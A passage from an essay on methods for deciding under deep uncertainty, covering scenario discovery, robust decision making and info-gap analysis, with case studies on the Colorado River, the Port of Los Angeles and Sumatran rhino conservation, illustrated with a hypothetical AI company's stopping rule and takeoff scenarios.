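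Very few of the runs ended well. Tufts University's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019) describes one successful run, in which the world moves to carbon-neutral energy by 2030 and the climate responds weakly to emissions. If the climate responds more strongly, the chance of keeping warming to 2°C by 2100 shrinks, and in some scenarios it is already gone. Jonathan Lamontagne, who led the study, concludes that uncertainty can be a good reason to act immediately.

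All 5.2 million runs use DICE's equations, so they all leave out whatever DICE leaves out. The finding about the main driver also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. An input that is varied widely usually explains more of the differences in the results than one that is hardly varied, so a narrower range of policies would have made policy look less important.

### Hidden probabilities

A critic can object to the word "few" in the university's headline for a related reason. It refers to a number of runs, which depends on the ranges the researchers sampled. If readers are supposed to judge how worried to be from the share of runs that end badly, then the researchers have treated every run as equally likely, which means they have used probabilities after all without defending them.

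The stopping-rule example shows how large the effect can be. The rule fails in 21% of runs if the warning time ranges from 4 to 13 months. If the analyst extends the range to 23 months, with the same plan and the same world, there are 200 runs and still only 21 failures, so the share falls to about 10%.

Two analysts who agree on the range of takeoff speeds can still get different shares of very fast takeoffs, depending on which variable they sample evenly. Suppose AI capabilities might double every month at the fastest and every ten months at the slowest. If one analyst samples the doubling time evenly, 11% of runs have a doubling time under two months. If the other samples the number of doublings per year evenly, 56% do. Neither analyst has made any claim about which speeds are more likely.

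Defenders of the method reply that its result is the weaknesses it finds in a plan, not the share of runs in which the plan fails. Bankes describes sampling as a search for critical cases, guided by human judgement, and says that an analysis should produce an argument that people can inspect without relying on the computer. Similarly, a lawyer who looks for holes in a contract doesn't claim that they are a random sample of future disputes. One run in which a plan fails under believable assumptions shows a weakness, however many other runs the analyst did.

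On this view the conditions matter more than the count, and they can be more stable. If the analyst extends the range of warning times to 23 months, the box "warning at most 8 months, stopping at least 6" still contains 25 runs and 19 failures. But the conditions can also change. If the analyst instead extends the stopping time to 20 months and leaves the warning time at 4 to 13, the plan fails in 115 of 200 runs. PRIM then finds that a single condition, stopping takes 11 months or more, covers 94 of the failures with a density of 94%. The description no longer includes the warning time, although the warning time matters exactly as much as before. PRIM chooses its slices by counting runs, so the ranges influence which conditions it reports. Bryant's slides listed the relationship between sampling and the significance of a scenario as a subject for further theoretical work.

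The reply therefore holds for claims that a plan can fail and for the underlying pattern of where it fails, but not for claims that a plan works in 90% of scenarios or that few scenarios end well. Satisficing has the same weakness when it involves counting the scenarios in which an option meets its requirement. An analyst can at least repeat the search with other ranges and report which conclusions change.

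People still have to judge how likely the failure conditions are, since almost any plan fails in some conceivable case, but the method makes this easier by postponing the judgement until the search has found them. Suppose that rehearsing the stop lowers a plan's score by 2 points in every case but prevents a loss of 40 points when the warning is short and stopping is slow. The rehearsal is worth it on average if the probability of that combination is above 5%. People can discuss whether it is without first agreeing on probabilities for everything else in the model.

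Lamontagne and colleagues go partway towards this. They call their pathways "probabilistic", but they report them separately for different strengths of the climate's response to carbon dioxide. Readers who disagree about that response can look at the results for the value they think is right, though they still have to accept the study's sampling of the other inputs.

### The scenarios people write by hand for AI

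Governments and forecasters have mostly prepared for AI with small sets of scenarios written by experts. A recent example is the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026). *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) explains that the OECD used trend analysis, horizon scanning and maps of the main drivers of progress. The scenarios range from a plateau through a slowdown to continued or accelerated progress. The OECD gives the scenarios no probabilities and says that current evidence cannot rule any out.

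In 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. It built them around five uncertainties: how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. Two settings for each uncertainty would already give 32 combinations, so the five scenarios leave out at least 27. AI 2027 covers fewer possibilities in more detail, with one story that branches into two endings. Its writers told the story they considered most plausible, then added the more hopeful ending.

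People who write scenarios by hand usually decide which few factors matter before seeing the consequences. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen argue that this can discard plausible and surprising combinations, whereas scenario discovery explores all the listed factors first and simplifies afterwards. *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* (Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues, 2016) found that the great majority of climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios capture only part of the uncertainty.

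In climate research, experts had defined five standard scenarios for how society might develop. Julie Rozenberg and colleagues ran 286 versions of a model of the world economy to see which conditions lead to each scenario. In the tables that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compiled from these data, 132 of the 286 runs do not match any single one of the five. Some of those runs may be uninteresting, but nobody could have known that from the five scenarios alone.

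For AI, the most serious omission may be that the sets vary the pace of progress more than the quality of the response. Suppose the company in the earlier example tests its stopping rule on two scenarios, one with a warning time of 13 months and one with 4, and assumes in both that it can stop within 3 months. The rule passes both tests, so the company concludes that its plan works for both slow and fast takeoffs. But the plan depends on stopping within 3 months, an assumption the company never varied. A small set also can't show where between two scenarios a plan begins to fail, which someone needs to know to set a deadline or a safety margin.

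Hand-written scenarios do have an advantage, because a writer can include events that nobody has equations for. In AI 2027, spies steal an AI model and officials argue about whether to stop. Bankes warned that modellers tend to represent in detail whatever they can model well and ignore the rest. A takeoff model might be run millions of times with different returns to research and still contain no governments. Someone who reads AI 2027 can notice that a plan assumes nobody steals the AI model, and add theft as an input before the next set of runs.

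## Robust decision making and the repair of plans

Scenario discovery finds the conditions under which a plan fails. Robust decision making (RDM) adds a repair step, in which planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions and then test it again in the same way. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

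They define a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios, including when people with different values judge the results. It need not be the best in any scenario. In the payoff table from the first section, Prepare is robust because it is never more than 15 points behind the best option, although it is never the sole best option.

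Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried the method on global sustainable development. None of their fixed strategies, such as Stay the Course and Crash Effort, was robust. They then tested strategies built around near-term milestones and looked for the future in which one of these did worst. Next they tried a version with a "safety valve" and searched for its worst case too.

### How the cycle works

Planners first sort the problem into four parts, which RAND labels with the letters XLRM. The stopping rule from the last section, under which a company halts development when it sees a clear sign of danger, can serve as an example:

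- Outside uncertainties (X) are things the planners don't control, such as how many months pass between the sign and the danger, and how long an unprepared company needs to stop.
- Policy levers (L) are actions the planners can choose, such as rehearsing a stop.
- Relationships (R) connect these two to the results, usually through a computer model. Here, the plan fails if stopping takes longer than the warning time.
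- Measures (M) are the standards for judging the results, such as whether the company stops in time and how much the precautions cost.

The planners then test a candidate plan in many futures. The stopping rule failed in 21 of 100 runs, and in 19 of those the warning was at most 8 months and stopping took at least 6. The planners can then look for hedges, which are additions to the plan that help under those conditions. If rehearsals take two months off a slow stop, the plan fails in 10 runs. If the company also agrees to act on weaker signs of danger, which gives it two more months of warning, the plan fails in only 3 runs, all with an original warning of at most 5 months and an unrehearsed stop of at least 9.

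We assume both hedges lose points in every run. Rehearsals lose 2, as in the last section, and the earlier alarm loses another 6 because it will sometimes be false.

| Plan | Failures in 100 runs | Cost in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule alone | 21 | 0 |
| With rehearsals | 10 | 2 |
| With rehearsals and an earlier alarm | 3 | 8 |

The planners show these trade-offs to the decision makers, who need a probability only at this point. If failing to stop in time loses 40 points and the earlier alarm lowers the score by 6, the alarm is worthwhile when the chance that it makes the difference is above 6/40, or 15%. It makes the difference if the company, even after rehearsals, would otherwise stop one or two months too late. That happens in 7 of the 100 runs, but a share of runs is not a probability. The company might get a better estimate from the rehearsals. Two managers who put the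 chance at 20% and 60% should both want the earlier alarm, because both estimates are above 15%.

After adding a hedge, the planners have to test the plan again, because the hedge may have created a new weakness. Levi gives an example from climate policy in *How Can We Cope With Deep Climate Uncertainty?* People who worry that the climate may be very sensitive to emissions tend to favour an immediate switch to zero-carbon energy. This hedges against uncertainty about the climate but increases exposure to uncertainty about policy, because policies that ambitious are the furthest from past experience and more likely to fail politically. If they fail, the world may be left with coal. The planners' earlier alarm could have a similar problem if staff learn from false alarms to respond slowly.

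Computers can help look for such weaknesses. *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of RDM (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020), describes an early application in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for cleaner technology. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures and concentrated on the five uncertain inputs that mattered most. Their chart of the results plots the probability of severe climate damage against the probability of market conditions that slow the spread of new technology. The combination is the better choice when both probabilities are moderate or high. A computer then searched for counterexamples among the inputs they had set aside. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexamples, but it was limited to futures that their model could represent.

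### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states, as well as part of Mexico. In 2010, the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal water agency, began studying whether the river could keep meeting their needs. The Bureau chose robust decision making (RDM) after RAND examined whether the method was suitable. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes the study, which looked 50 years ahead and considered climate change along with other pressures.

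The analysts took river flows from historical records, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models. They combined these with six scenarios of water demand and two of reservoir operation to produce 23,508 futures, and simulated the river month by month to 2060 in each. They focused mainly on two of the requirements. Enough water had to flow from the upper states to the lower ones, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

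Existing management failed in many of these futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record includes such conditions. They are dangerous partly because the states' 1922 agreement and a 1944 treaty with Mexico together allot 16.5 million acre-feet a year. The conditions that threatened the upper states appeared only in projections of declining flow.

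The states and other interested parties then put together four packages of repairs. One gave priority to reliable supply and another to the environment. A third combined every option from those two, and a fourth included only the options they shared. In the simulations, a manager checked the reservoirs and recent flows every year and adopted the next most cost-effective option whenever they fell below set limits.

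In the futures with declining flow, the reliability and all-inclusive packages led to the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead, but they cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. The analysis did not settle which was worth more, but it identified options that consistently improved the system. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, list these as urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination.

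None of the packages was enough in every future. In a later analysis, Evan Bloom found that even plans that adapt to the state of the river invest too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also calculated that if people believe the probability of a severe decline in flow is around 30%, they should conclude that the whole list of options is probably inadequate and that the region will probably need more radical measures, such as water markets or new technologies.

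By 2015, the states and the Bureau were developing the options with the least regret. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) reports that the Bureau had also begun to explore this family of methods through the study, and describes the region's ongoing drought as unexpectedly long and severe. So the analysis seems to have influenced plans. It is much harder to tell whether the region is better off as a result, because nobody knows what the states would have done without the analysis. Conservation is an obvious response to a water shortage, and a conventional study might well have recommended it too.

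### Raising terminals at the Port of Los Angeles

The second case is smaller, but it shows more exactly how the question about probability comes last. In *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) asked whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect its facilities against extreme sea-level rise the next time it upgrades them. If the Port does nothing and floods become too frequent, it has to rebuild early and loses the remaining value of the old structure.

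They began with the underside of the container terminals, where high-voltage cables run about 9 feet above mean sea level, and assumed that protection would add 1% to the cost of an upgrade. They gave the well-understood part of sea-level rise a probability distribution, but gave five other inputs only a range: the speed and starting date of any abrupt rise, how much the sea level varies from hour to hour (including storm surges), how long the terminal lasts, and how much flooding the Port would tolerate.

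Protection paid for itself in 173 of 500 cases. Scenario discovery identified three conditions under which it usually does. An abrupt rise in sea level has to start soon enough and be fast enough to bring the total rise to roughly 2 metres by 2100. The terminal has to last more than 50 years, and the hourly variation in sea level has to become at least 3% larger than it is now. Protection paid off in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions.

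Only at this point did the researchers ask how likely the conditions would have to be. Protection is worthwhile on average if

P × average gain under the three conditions > (1 − P) × average loss otherwise

where P is the probability that all three hold. The threshold came out at 7%, which means that the average gain is about 13 times the average loss.

Two sets of sea-level projections gave the first condition a probability of 14% to 16%. For all three conditions to have a joint probability of 7%, the other two would need a joint probability of at least 44% to 50%, depending on the projections. No terminal at the Port had ever lasted more than 50 years, and a 3% increase in hourly variation was at the high end of the evidence. Lempert and colleagues therefore concluded that the Port could reasonably decide against protection. A conventional probabilistic analysis they ran for comparison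 supported the same decision.

The Port estimated that protection would cost 25% of an upgrade, not 1%, which made the case against protecting the terminals much stronger. Of the four facilities in the study, only the Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing, about 6 feet above mean sea level, deserved serious consideration at that price. The threshold probability for the crossing was 14%, and the sea-level condition alone had a probability of about 34%.

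The thresholds depend on assumptions about probability that entered the analysis before its final step. To calculate the average gain and the average loss, the researchers treated all the sampled cases within each group as equally likely, so the averages depended on the ranges they chose to sample. If they had sampled abrupt rises faster than their limit of 30 millimetres a year, the average gain under the three conditions would probably have been larger and the threshold lower.

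The 2012 paper does not report what the Port did afterwards. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) call the work an "idealized case study" in the journal version, *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, and explain that they chose the Port because it was interesting and convenient. The Port's technical staff supplied data and commented on the results. The Port of Los Angeles' *Sea Level Rise Adaptation Study* (2018) suggests that the Port took the problem seriously, but it is not evidence that RAND's analysis changed a decision. The case demonstrates a way of reasoning, but there is less evidence of its use as practical advice than there is for the Colorado study.

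### The argument for robust satisficing

RDM's developers wrote in 2006 that empirical testing was needed to show whether the method leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is too young to have a suitable track record, because the effects of long-term policies take so long to appear. They add that evidence that traditional methods fail would not be enough, since it would support every rival method equally. For now, they argue, RDM's rule for choosing between plans has to be judged on whether it makes sense in theory.

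RDM may not have such a rule. According to the same 2006 article, RDM does not determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs. But its developers also recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option whose results are acceptable across the widest range of futures. Another version means choosing the option whose expected result is acceptable under as many different probability estimates as possible.

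The main argument for this rule is that a policy that is best according to one estimate can be disastrous according to others that fit the evidence just as well. This is a worry about the philosopher John Broome's advice that policymakers do their best with probabilities and then maximise expected value. In the section on averaging, an analyst who put 3% on an intelligence explosion preferred Proceed to Prepare, by 90 points to 85. If the evidence also allows an estimate of 30%, with the rest divided equally between the other two models, Proceed scores 63 by that estimate and Prepare scores 76, so the analyst would be risking 13 points to gain 5.

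Worst-case rules avoid this problem but depend only on the most extreme estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that do about equally well if markets work as textbooks describe, and about equally badly if markets fail severely. One policy does better across the wide range of cases in between. That advantage doesn't count under a worst-case rule, but it does under robust satisficing.

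They also compare the probability estimates to voters. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter names one favourite, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, its supporters may split 30% to 30% and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, people can vote for every option they find acceptable, so listing two versions doesn't hurt the combination. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, which is an advantage because a planner can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

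The advantage depends on a fixed standard for what is acceptable. RDM analysts usually measure regret instead, and an option's regret changes with the list of options. If an option is acceptable when its regret is at most 30 points, "Stop now" fails under model A in the first section's table. But once the company rules out "Proceed", "Stop now" passes under every model, as "Prepare" does.

RDM's developers defend regret by saying that decision makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for having passed up a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding such reversals matters more, especially when the aim is to prevent catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were already unavoidable, even the best policy would end in catastrophe, yet its regret would be zero.

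A fixed standard has a different problem, because it can permit wasteful options. At a requirement of 50 points, a wasteful version of Prepare that scores 5 points less under every model (85, 75 and 50) still passes under all three. If every option that passes often enough is permissible, a company may choose the wasteful version for no reason. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing can be a first test, after which the decision maker discards any option that is worse than another in every future. But they see a more serious gap in the argument from voting, which shows only that approval voting is better than counting first choices. There are many other voting methods, and some need no standard of acceptability.

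### Expected value in disguise

Counting the futures in which a plan is acceptable amounts to treating them all as equally likely, as the last section explained. In 1972, the operations researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta pointed out that counting successes, as a similar rule of theirs did, is the same as maximising expected value with equal probabilities, if every acceptable result is worth 1 and every other result 0.

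The payoff table shows the equivalence. At a requirement of 50 points, Proceed passes under 2/3 of the models, while Prepare and Stop now both pass under all of them. Giving each model a probability of one third and replacing each payoff with 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't would produce exactly the same scores, but it loses most of the information in the payoffs.

As with any equal weighting, the result of approval voting depends on which models the analyst includes, though adding a duplicate option does not change how the others rank. At a requirement of 65 points, each of the three options passes under two of the three models. If the analyst adds a second version of the intelligence explosion model with the same payoffs, Stop now passes under three of the four models and wins. If the analyst instead adds a second version of model A, in which bottlenecks hold progress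 back, Proceed and Prepare tie for first.

An advocate of robust satisficing might try to escape by counting probability estimates instead of futures. Critics who favour expected utility (expected value, with results measured by how good they are) answer with an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose that the evidence allows two estimates for an intelligence explosion, 10% and 50%, and that someone gives them equal weight. If these weights are that person's probabilities for which estimate is correct, then the person's own probability for an explosion is

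0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

A person who gives precise weights to the estimates has a precise probability of an explosion. The critics find it inconsistent for that person to say the evidence is too poor for one.

One reply is that none of the estimates is correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that incomplete evidence can justify only an imprecise opinion, even for a perfectly rational person. On this view, 10% and 50% are parts of a single vague opinion, not alternative estimates of which one could be true. The weights then measure only how much of that opinion supports an option, and Savage's calculation doesn't apply.

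Mogensen and Thorstad take this reply seriously but are unsure how many people it will persuade. The RDM literature often describes probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists. The reply also doesn't help with the more common kind of RDM analysis, which counts futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen. They find it harder there to answer the objection that RDM implicitly uses probabilities.

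Other philosophers have replied to Savage that the spread of the estimates can matter as well as their average. Someone could accept the 30% and still prefer an option that does well at both 10% and 50%, much as the ambiguity-averse decision makers in the section on averaging do. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can no longer claim to do without precise probabilities.

A planner can avoid most of this dispute by using RDM's cycle without its rule for choosing. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher Casey Helgeson, who argues that such methods mainly help people frame a decision, whereas decision theory focuses on the choice. The Port of Los Angeles study fits that description. The researchers used the search for failures to find out which probability to ask about, and they got the 7% threshold from an expected-value calculation. The critics should accept that calculation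 if they accept the averages behind it.

The same approach works for the stopping rule as long as everyone's estimate is on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold falls between the estimates of two managers, one who thinks there is a 5% chance that the earlier alarm makes the difference and another who thinks there is a 40% chance. They can see what they disagree about, but they still need a way to decide. Counting the runs in which the alarm helps would only replace their two estimates with a third that nobody has defended.

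## Info-gap analysis and how wrong an estimate may be

Managers who can't agree on a probability can instead ask how wrong their company's best estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, invented info-gap analysis to answer this question. An "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide well. The method doesn't require anyone to say how probable an error is or how large it could get.

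### The three parts

An info-gap analysis needs a best estimate, a family of sets around that estimate, and a requirement. In the payoff table, let the uncertain quantity be c, the weight on model C (intelligence explosion), and split the rest equally between A and B. The expected values are then

- Proceed: 90 − 90c
- Prepare: 85 − 30c
- Stop now: 62.5 + 7.5c

Suppose the best estimate of c is 0.10. The sets contain every possible value within a distance h of it:

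U(h) = all c from 0 to 1 with |c − 0.10| ≤ h

Ben-Haim calls h the horizon of uncertainty, and nobody has to specify its correct value. When h is 0, the set contains only the best estimate. As h grows, each set contains all the smaller ones. At h = 0.05 the set runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and at h = 0.30 it runs from 0 to 0.40.

The requirement is the worst result the decision maker would accept. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) gives the example of a regulator who insists that the probability of failure stay below one in a million per year. Some people discover their requirement only on reflection. A firm's owner may want it to survive as long as possible, but be satisfied with another 40 years.

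An option's robustness is the largest h at which it still meets the requirement in the worst case:

robustness = max { h : lowest expected value over U(h) ≥ requirement }

If the required score is 60, Proceed passes as long as its score, 90 − 90c, is at least 60, so c can be as high as 0.33, which is 0.23 above the best estimate. Prepare passes until c reaches 0.83, an error of 0.73. Stop now never scores below 62.5, so it passes however wrong the estimate is.

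| Requirement | Proceed | Prepare | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | any error |
| 66 | 0.17 | 0.53 | fails at the best estimate |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.40 | fails at the best estimate |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.07 | fails at the best estimate |

Raising the requirement can only lower an option's robustness. Prepare scores 82 if the best estimate is right, so its robustness is zero when the requirement is 82, because any error in the wrong direction would put its score below that.

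### Why the ranking reverses

Stop now is the most robust option when the required score is 60 because its score hardly depends on c, but that score is too low to meet a requirement of 70. Prepare scores almost 19 points higher at the best estimate of c, but loses 3 points for every 0.1 that c rises. Both options tolerate any error in c if the requirement is 55 or lower. Stop now is more robust between 55 and 62.5, and Prepare is more robust above 62.5.

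Ben-Haim calls this "preference reversal" and thinks it is a very general feature of decisions under uncertainty. A typical case is the choice between a familiar technology and a new one that looks better but is less well understood. People should keep the familiar one if it reliably does what they need, and otherwise take a chance on the new one.

The method can also favor a different option than averaging does. If the best estimate of c is 0.05, Proceed has the higher expected value, 85.5 against 83.5 for Prepare. But for someone who needs at least 80, Prepare is still good enough if the estimate is off by as much as 0.12, and Proceed only if it is off by no more than 0.06. Choosing Prepare therefore gives up 2 points of expected value and roughly doubles the margin for error. Robustness usually means giving something up, as Hall (2010) pointed out in a talk on flood and climate policy,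 *Robust Decisions Under Uncertainty*, so people need to see how much they are giving up.

Opportuneness is the mirror image of robustness. It is the smallest error that would make a hoped-for result possible:

opportuneness = min { h : highest expected value over U(h) ≥ hoped-for result }

For opportuneness, a smaller number is better because it means a smaller error in the estimate could produce the hoped-for result. If the best estimate is 0.10 and the hoped-for result is 85, Proceed requires an error of only 0.04 and Prepare requires one of 0.10. Stop now cannot reach 85 with any error. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust, and notes that analysts in health and technological safety care mainly about robustness.

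An analyst can also let several estimates be wrong at once. The payoffs under C are at least as doubtful as c itself. Suppose each step of h allows c to be off by 0.1 and every payoff under C to be off by 10 points. At a requirement of 70, Prepare tolerates two steps, since c can rise to 0.30 while its payoff under C falls from 55 to 35:

0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 35 = 70

Proceed tolerates one step. Prepare's tolerance for errors in c has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20, because a lower payoff under C does more damage when C is more probable. The result depends on how the analyst matches the two kinds of error. If each step allowed 30 points instead of 10, Prepare would tolerate an error in c of only 0.12.

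### The Sumatran rhino

Ecologists have used the method a good deal. In 1987 Lynn Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving the Sumatran rhinoceros, and captive breeding had the highest expected value. When conservationists tried captive breeding, it failed to increase the population, and capturing wild animals did substantial harm to at least some groups. In *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) revisited a simplified version of the problem, using numbers they chose by judgement to illustrate the method. Apart from the probabilities of each cause, the entries are chances that a population survives for 30 years.

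| Cause of decline | Probability | Moving animals | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

They allowed every number to be wrong by the same percentage, while keeping the sum of the four probabilities at 1. Captive breeding is excellent against poaching but nearly useless against demographic accidents, the chance events that can wipe out a small population. In the worst case, those accidents are an even more likely cause than estimated, so captive breeding stops ranking first as the allowed error grows.

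Regan and colleagues report that the new reserve overtakes captive breeding once the estimates can be off by about 15%. They recommend captive breeding for managers who need an average survival chance of at least 0.12, but warn that its robustness is rather low. For managers who would accept 0.07, they recommend the reserve, which they calculate can tolerate errors of about 34%. No option reaches 0.20, even if every estimate is right.

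The 15% does not follow from the article's printed numbers and equations. If e is the allowed error, the guaranteed average is (1 − e)(0.14 − 0.05e) for the reserve and (1 − e)(0.195 − 0.185e) for captive breeding, and the two are equal when e is about 41%. Both options then guarantee about 0.07, so they are about equally robust at that requirement. The reserve is more robust only for managers who would accept even less. The ranking does reverse, but in this example it does so only at a large error, and the reversal matters less than the article suggests.

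The failure of captive breeding does not vindicate the info-gap analysis either. Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for it, including bad luck and causes of decline that the original analysis left out. They also note that all four threats probably affect the rhino at the same time, whereas the table assumes that only one does. Because this error is in the table's structure, allowing for a percentage error in each entry does not account for it.

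### Floods in the Trent catchment

Hine and Hall (2010), in *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis*, applied the method to flood risk in the catchment of the River Trent in England. They used ordinary probabilities for the natural variation in floods and info-gap sets for what analysts don't know, including how far to trust a model of where the water will go and how to estimate the frequency of rare floods. Estimating that frequency is hardest on rivers without gauges, where the analyst has to borrow records from similar rivers. They combined both sources of uncertainty in an example flood management decision.

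This is a sensible way to divide the problem, since it uses good statistics where they exist. But the info-gap sets need a starting point. Hine and Hall assumed that the true values cluster somewhat around a central estimate, though nobody knows how widely.

### Testing the neighbourhood of a guess

That assumption is central to a long dispute. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap analysis since 2006. Sniedovich (2007) argues in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that if uncertainty is severe, the best estimate is poor and probably far from the true value, so it makes no sense to test a plan only in the region around it. Once the sets around the estimate have grown far enough for an option to fail, nothing further out affects its robustness. He calls the untested area "No Man's Land".

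The option that info-gap analysis favours can depend on the starting estimate, and the method provides no way to choose that estimate. In the payoff table, at a requirement of 66, a best estimate of 0.10 for c favours Prepare, which tolerates an error of 0.53, while Stop now misses the requirement even if the estimate is correct. A best estimate of 0.60 favours Stop now, which tolerates an error of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for Prepare. This range for c is plausible, since the probabilities that Erdil and Kokotajlo gave in their debate are almost as far apart.

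In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two securities and needs a return of at least 10. If the best estimates of their returns are 16 and 14, info-gap analysis puts 60% into the first. If they are 20 and 20, it puts half into each, and the plan appears almost twice as robust. The analysis therefore gives the investor no good reason to choose either plan unless there is a good reason to prefer one pair of estimates.

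Sniedovich also proves that info-gap robustness is a special case of the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. In the proof, the decision maker chooses h along with the option, and the pair scores h if the requirement holds throughout the set and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing the pair with the best worst-case score then gives exactly the info-gap answer. In *Response to Burgman and Regan*, Sniedovich (2014) adds that mathematicians already used the same measure, called the "radius of stability".

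The proof is correct, but it matters more for the claim that info-gap theory is radically new than for anyone using it. The two rules can still recommend different options, because the proof changes what counts as a payoff. The worst-case rule picks Stop now when applied directly to the expected values over every possible c, while info-gap analysis with a requirement of 70 picks Prepare. Ben-Haim replies that the rules address different questions. Worst-case analysis finds how bad things can get, which is useful if someone can say what the limits of the possible are. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a model can be before the result is unacceptable, which doesn't require knowing the maximum error.

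Ben-Haim answers the more serious charge by arguing that starting from an estimate doesn't confine the analysis to values near it. Large robustness means that the plan works over a wide range, and small robustness means that the analyst should not trust the plan far from the estimate. The example supports this reply. Prepare's robustness of 0.53 means that it meets the requirement for every c from 0 to 0.63, which includes the rival estimate of 0.60. Stop now meets it for every c from 0.47 to 1. The choice of starting estimate changes the plans' ranking but not these ranges.

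But the method is supposed to rank the options. Ben-Haim defends its ranking by arguing that the more robust option is often also more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In the table, this is true of Prepare and Proceed. At a requirement of 66, Proceed passes for c up to 0.27 and Prepare for c up to 0.63. Prepare therefore succeeds whenever Proceed does, so no belief about c could make Proceed more likely to succeed.

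The argument fails for Prepare and Stop now, because each passes at some values of c where the other doesn't. Which is more likely to succeed depends on whether c is more likely to be below 0.47 or above 0.63, and that is a question about probability. Ben-Haim accepts that the link between robustness and success does not always hold, but also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets use robust strategies. Animals and investors make similar bets repeatedly, so those that bet badly tend to drop out, whereas nobody will get to repeat the decision about takeoff.

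Hine and Hall's assumption would close the gap by making values near the estimate more likely than values far from it. But this is an assumption about likelihood, and info-gap analysis is presented as a method that needs none. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich objects that the assumption doesn't appear in Ben-Haim's books, and quotes a 2009 report for the British Environment Agency that calls a similar assumption "paradoxical" in work on severe uncertainty.

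### An outside assessment

*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method. Two of the four concerns it raised are close to Sniedovich's: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, and the analysis is local.

Their third concern is that analysts choose the shape of the sets more or less arbitrarily. With a requirement of 66 and a best estimate of 0.53, Prepare tolerates an error of 0.10 and Stop now one of 0.06. An analyst who suspects the estimate is too low might let the sets grow twice as fast upwards as downwards. Prepare's tolerance then falls to 0.05, below Stop now's. A study of how to conserve fynbos, a South African shrubland, also found that info-gap results can be sensitive to the choice of uncertainty model, according to an abstract on Technion's *Environmental Regulation* page. The study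 advised ecologists to use everything they know about the uncertainties, or at least to justify a model that assumes they know nothing.

The fourth is that users implicitly rely on judgments of plausibility. A robustness of 0.40 is reassuring only to someone who thinks errors larger than 0.40 are implausible. *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion* (2011) quotes a 2011 warning by Keith Hayes that analysts who chose the method to avoid specifying probabilities may be disappointed to find that they have to judge plausibility anyway.

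Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists used the method almost exclusively for parameter uncertainty and usually ignored errors in the structure of their models, which can be just as severe. In the payoff table, varying c covers some structural uncertainty because c is the weight on a model. But the method, like averaging, misses any takeoff model that nobody has listed.

A passage in *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion* (2013) advises against using info-gap analysis as a default, but does not conclude that people should abandon it. It says future users should argue why the method would give insight into their particular problem. That seems right. The critics have shown that a robustness figure can't replace knowledge of the starting estimate, but where people have that knowledge, the figure is easy to calculate and explain.

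### When it suits a takeoff decision

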